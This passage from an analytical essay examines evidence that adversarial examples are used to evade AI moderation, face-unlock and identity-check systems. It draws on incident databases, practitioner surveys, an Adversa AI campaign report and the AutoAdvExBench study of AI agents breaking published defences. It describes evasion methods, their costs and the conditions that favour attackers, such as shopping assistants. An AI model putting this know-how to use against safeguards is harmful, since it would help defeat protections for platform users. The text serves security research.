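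In September 2025, ATLAS began to grade the evidence for each technique, and users can filter by this "maturity". The grades help little here because the techniques are so broad. The Azure exercise and the Shanghai fraud both include a step called "Evade AI Model", but only the Azure red team computed adversarial examples, while the fraudsters used stolen photographs. A high grade for that technique could therefore rest entirely on attacks that involved no adversarial examples.

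Platforms' transparency reports don't show whether anyone has used adversarial examples to evade moderation. They mainly count what a platform has removed, which excludes any picture that got past every check. Some platforms also estimate how much forbidden material users saw. These estimates can include missed pictures, but they don't show how any of them got through.

Better records may come from a common format. ETSI, a European standards body, has used the taxonomy by Bieringer and colleagues as the basis for a standard on reporting AI incidents. The standard records the type of attack separately from the harm and allows anonymous reports. Bieringer and colleagues expect mandatory reporting to produce more reports from affected companies, but under the AI Act the public may never see those reports.

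### What practitioners have seen

Anonymous surveys avoid some of these problems, because people can describe an attack without embarrassing their employer. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) asked 139 people who worked with machine learning whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems, and 24 (17.3%) said yes.

| What the 24 described | Replies |
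|---|---|
| Attack on machine learning | 5 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other security problem, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
| Too little detail to tell | 9 |

Of the five attacks on machine learning, three were evasion and two were poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the training data. None of the evasion cases is clearly an adversarial example. One involved job seekers who "spam to optimize their strategy for job search". The other two involved image recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose.

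Another respondent described a case closer to content moderation, in which users tried different comments to find out what triggered the company's abuse and spam filters, then shared what they learned. This is a query attack done by hand, like the dots and grids on Instagram.

The survey could easily have missed rare attacks. Even if the 139 respondents were a random sample and all nine vague replies were irrelevant, about 2% of practitioners could have seen an attack without the survey finding a clear case. The sample was not random, and its largest groups worked in healthcare and IT security. Respondents could also report only attacks they had noticed.

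*When Your AI Becomes a Target* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2024) combined earlier reports with newly collected ones, for a total of 32 AI security incidents. Many resulted from ignoring ordinary good practice in security and privacy. Published accounts left out so much about the company and its system that the researchers could not properly study the attackers' motives. The same omissions would make it hard to tell whether an attacker had computed an adversarial example.

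### Adversa AI's report of a mass campaign

The security firm Adversa AI claims to have found attacks of the kind the databases lack. Its post *Content moderation systems of two biggest and most popular internet platforms*, which is undated but appears to be from late 2022 or soon after, describes pornographic pictures covered with "noise in the form of lines". People who clicked on them reached a website with versions for more than 20 regions, where some pages prompted them to download a malicious "update". A few weeks later, the firm found similar pictures advertising profiles with nude content on a second social network.

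Several public moderation services rated the pictures 100% safe when the firm tested them. The pictures also fooled a model that the firm then trained itself on an openly available dataset. The firm concluded that somebody had designed the lines to defeat many filters at once, in a campaign affecting millions of users.

The software rated the pornographic pictures as safer than harmless ones, which scored only about 90% safe. An optimisation procedure can easily produce such extreme scores, because it keeps raising the score after the picture has passed. But lines might also produce them by hiding the body so well that a detector finds nothing suspicious.

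The lines' success on several models is weaker evidence of design than Adversa AI suggests, because ordinary noise and blur also worked on more than one detector in the Tieba study, without any optimisation. The firm wrote that it wanted to check whether the lines were random or designed, but it reports no comparison with random lines of the same thickness and strength, which would have been the obvious test. Putting the same lines on other nude pictures would also have helped, since a pattern computed for one picture should usually work less well on another.

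The post does not name the platforms or the moderation services, say how many pictures were involved, or give data to support the "millions of users". It cites no confirmation from either platform or from independent researchers. The firm sells protection against such attacks, so it had a commercial reason to make the case sound alarming. The campaign may well have been real, since obfuscated pornographic adverts on large platforms are entirely believable. There is no proof that anyone computed the lines, but they are a better candidate for a computed attack than the white dots on the fake celebrity profile, because somebody at least tested the pictures on working filters.

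### Whether attacks are getting cheaper

Even if nobody is using computed attacks now, they could become common if they no longer required an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI agents, language models that can write and run code, could do the expert's job of breaking 75 published defences against adversarial examples. For each defence, an agent received the code, 1,000 pictures and a limit on how much it could change them. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy fell to less than half of its normal level.

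Twenty-four of the defences came from a self-study course, which presents them in short, clear code. The other 51 came from code that researchers had released with their papers or that others had written to reproduce those papers.

| Model | Textbook-style defences broken, out of 24 | Research defences broken, out of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 6 or 9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 11 |

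The paper gives three different results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on research code: 13% in the abstract, 6 of 51 in the text and 9 of 51 in a figure caption. The detailed results support 6 of 51. Whichever is correct, the model did far worse on research code than on the textbook versions.

Most of the difficulty was programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 research defences, and in 20 cases it never got the defence running in a usable form. It could compute gradients for 22 defences and broke half of them. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the agents kept calling functions that did not exist in that version.

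This kind of obstacle tends to shrink as models get better at programming. Carlini and colleagues noted that scores on a test of repairing real software had risen from 4% to 55% in under a year. Coding agents have improved considerably since early 2025, so current models would probably do much better than the 2025 results.

The attempts were also cheap, averaging $0.51 per defence with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $3.74 with OpenAI's o1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke six research defences in 51 attempts, so each success cost a little over $4. These figures exclude the computer it ran on and the work of building a specialised agent. That work was essential, since general-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences.

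The benchmark gives the agent the full code of the system it is trying to fool, which attackers on a platform usually lack. It therefore measures how hard expertise is to obtain, not the chance of getting past a real moderation system. For attacks on undefended models, expertise was already a small obstacle. More computing power may not help much either. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* found that testing more candidate changes at each step brought only limited gains.

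Cheaper expertise could still make adversarial examples worth using. In the invented example of a fraudster with 2,000 scam pictures, computing adversarial changes to the pictures was worth at most $8,100, less than the $10,000 cost of the tool. If an AI agent could build the tool for $500, it would pay for itself in one campaign. The agent would not make the fraudster's accounts cheaper or get the pictures past a human reviewer.

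### When a computed attack would pay

Computed attacks make most sense when five conditions hold together: the target uses one model that the attacker knows or can imitate, the attacker can test inputs without the target noticing, nobody looks at the input before it takes effect, success brings a high reward, and no simpler method works as well.

The last condition is the one most often missing today. The table gives a rough judgement of how close different systems come.

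| System | Known model | Private testing | No human check | High reward | No simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filters for adverts and nudity | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Matching against known material | Often | Often | Yes, if the match fails | Varies | No |
| Face unlock on phones | Partly | Yes | Yes | Sometimes | On some phones |
| Remote identity checks | Rarely | Rarely | Often | Yes | Rarely |
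| AI shopping assistants and fact-checkers | Partly | Yes | Often | Varies | Partly |

Hash matching meets the first three conditions better than most systems, because outsiders can run the common hashes on their own computers and a missed copy alerts nobody. But re-editing or screen-recording a video can be enough to evade it, as happened with the Christchurch video.

The case of phones is less clear, because a thief can buy the same model as the victim's and practise on it in private. But a computed disguise would be worth the trouble only on a phone that rejects photographs yet is easier to fool than the iPhone that stayed locked in RealAI's test. The disguise would also have to work within a few attempts.

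Beating identity checks offers the highest rewards, but fraudsters can do it by cheaply buying a victim's documents and video selfies. If better checks on the source of the video made bought videos unusable, an adversarial example would have to work in front of a real camera, which is harder.

AI shopping assistants probably come closest to meeting all five conditions. A seller can test an altered product picture on the public version of the assistant, and changes computed on open models have already worked on several commercial ones. The picture also has to look normal to buyers, which rules out blur and other crude alterations. However, a dishonest seller might do just as well with a false description or fake reviews. The published shopping attacks are also single demonstrations.

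Content moderation could move in the same direction if platforms adopt widely available vision-language models, because advertisers could test pictures on them in private. Blur and noise may also gradually stop working as models improve. If they do, and platforms also stop letting undisguised pictures through, advertisers would have their first good reason to compute adversarial changes.
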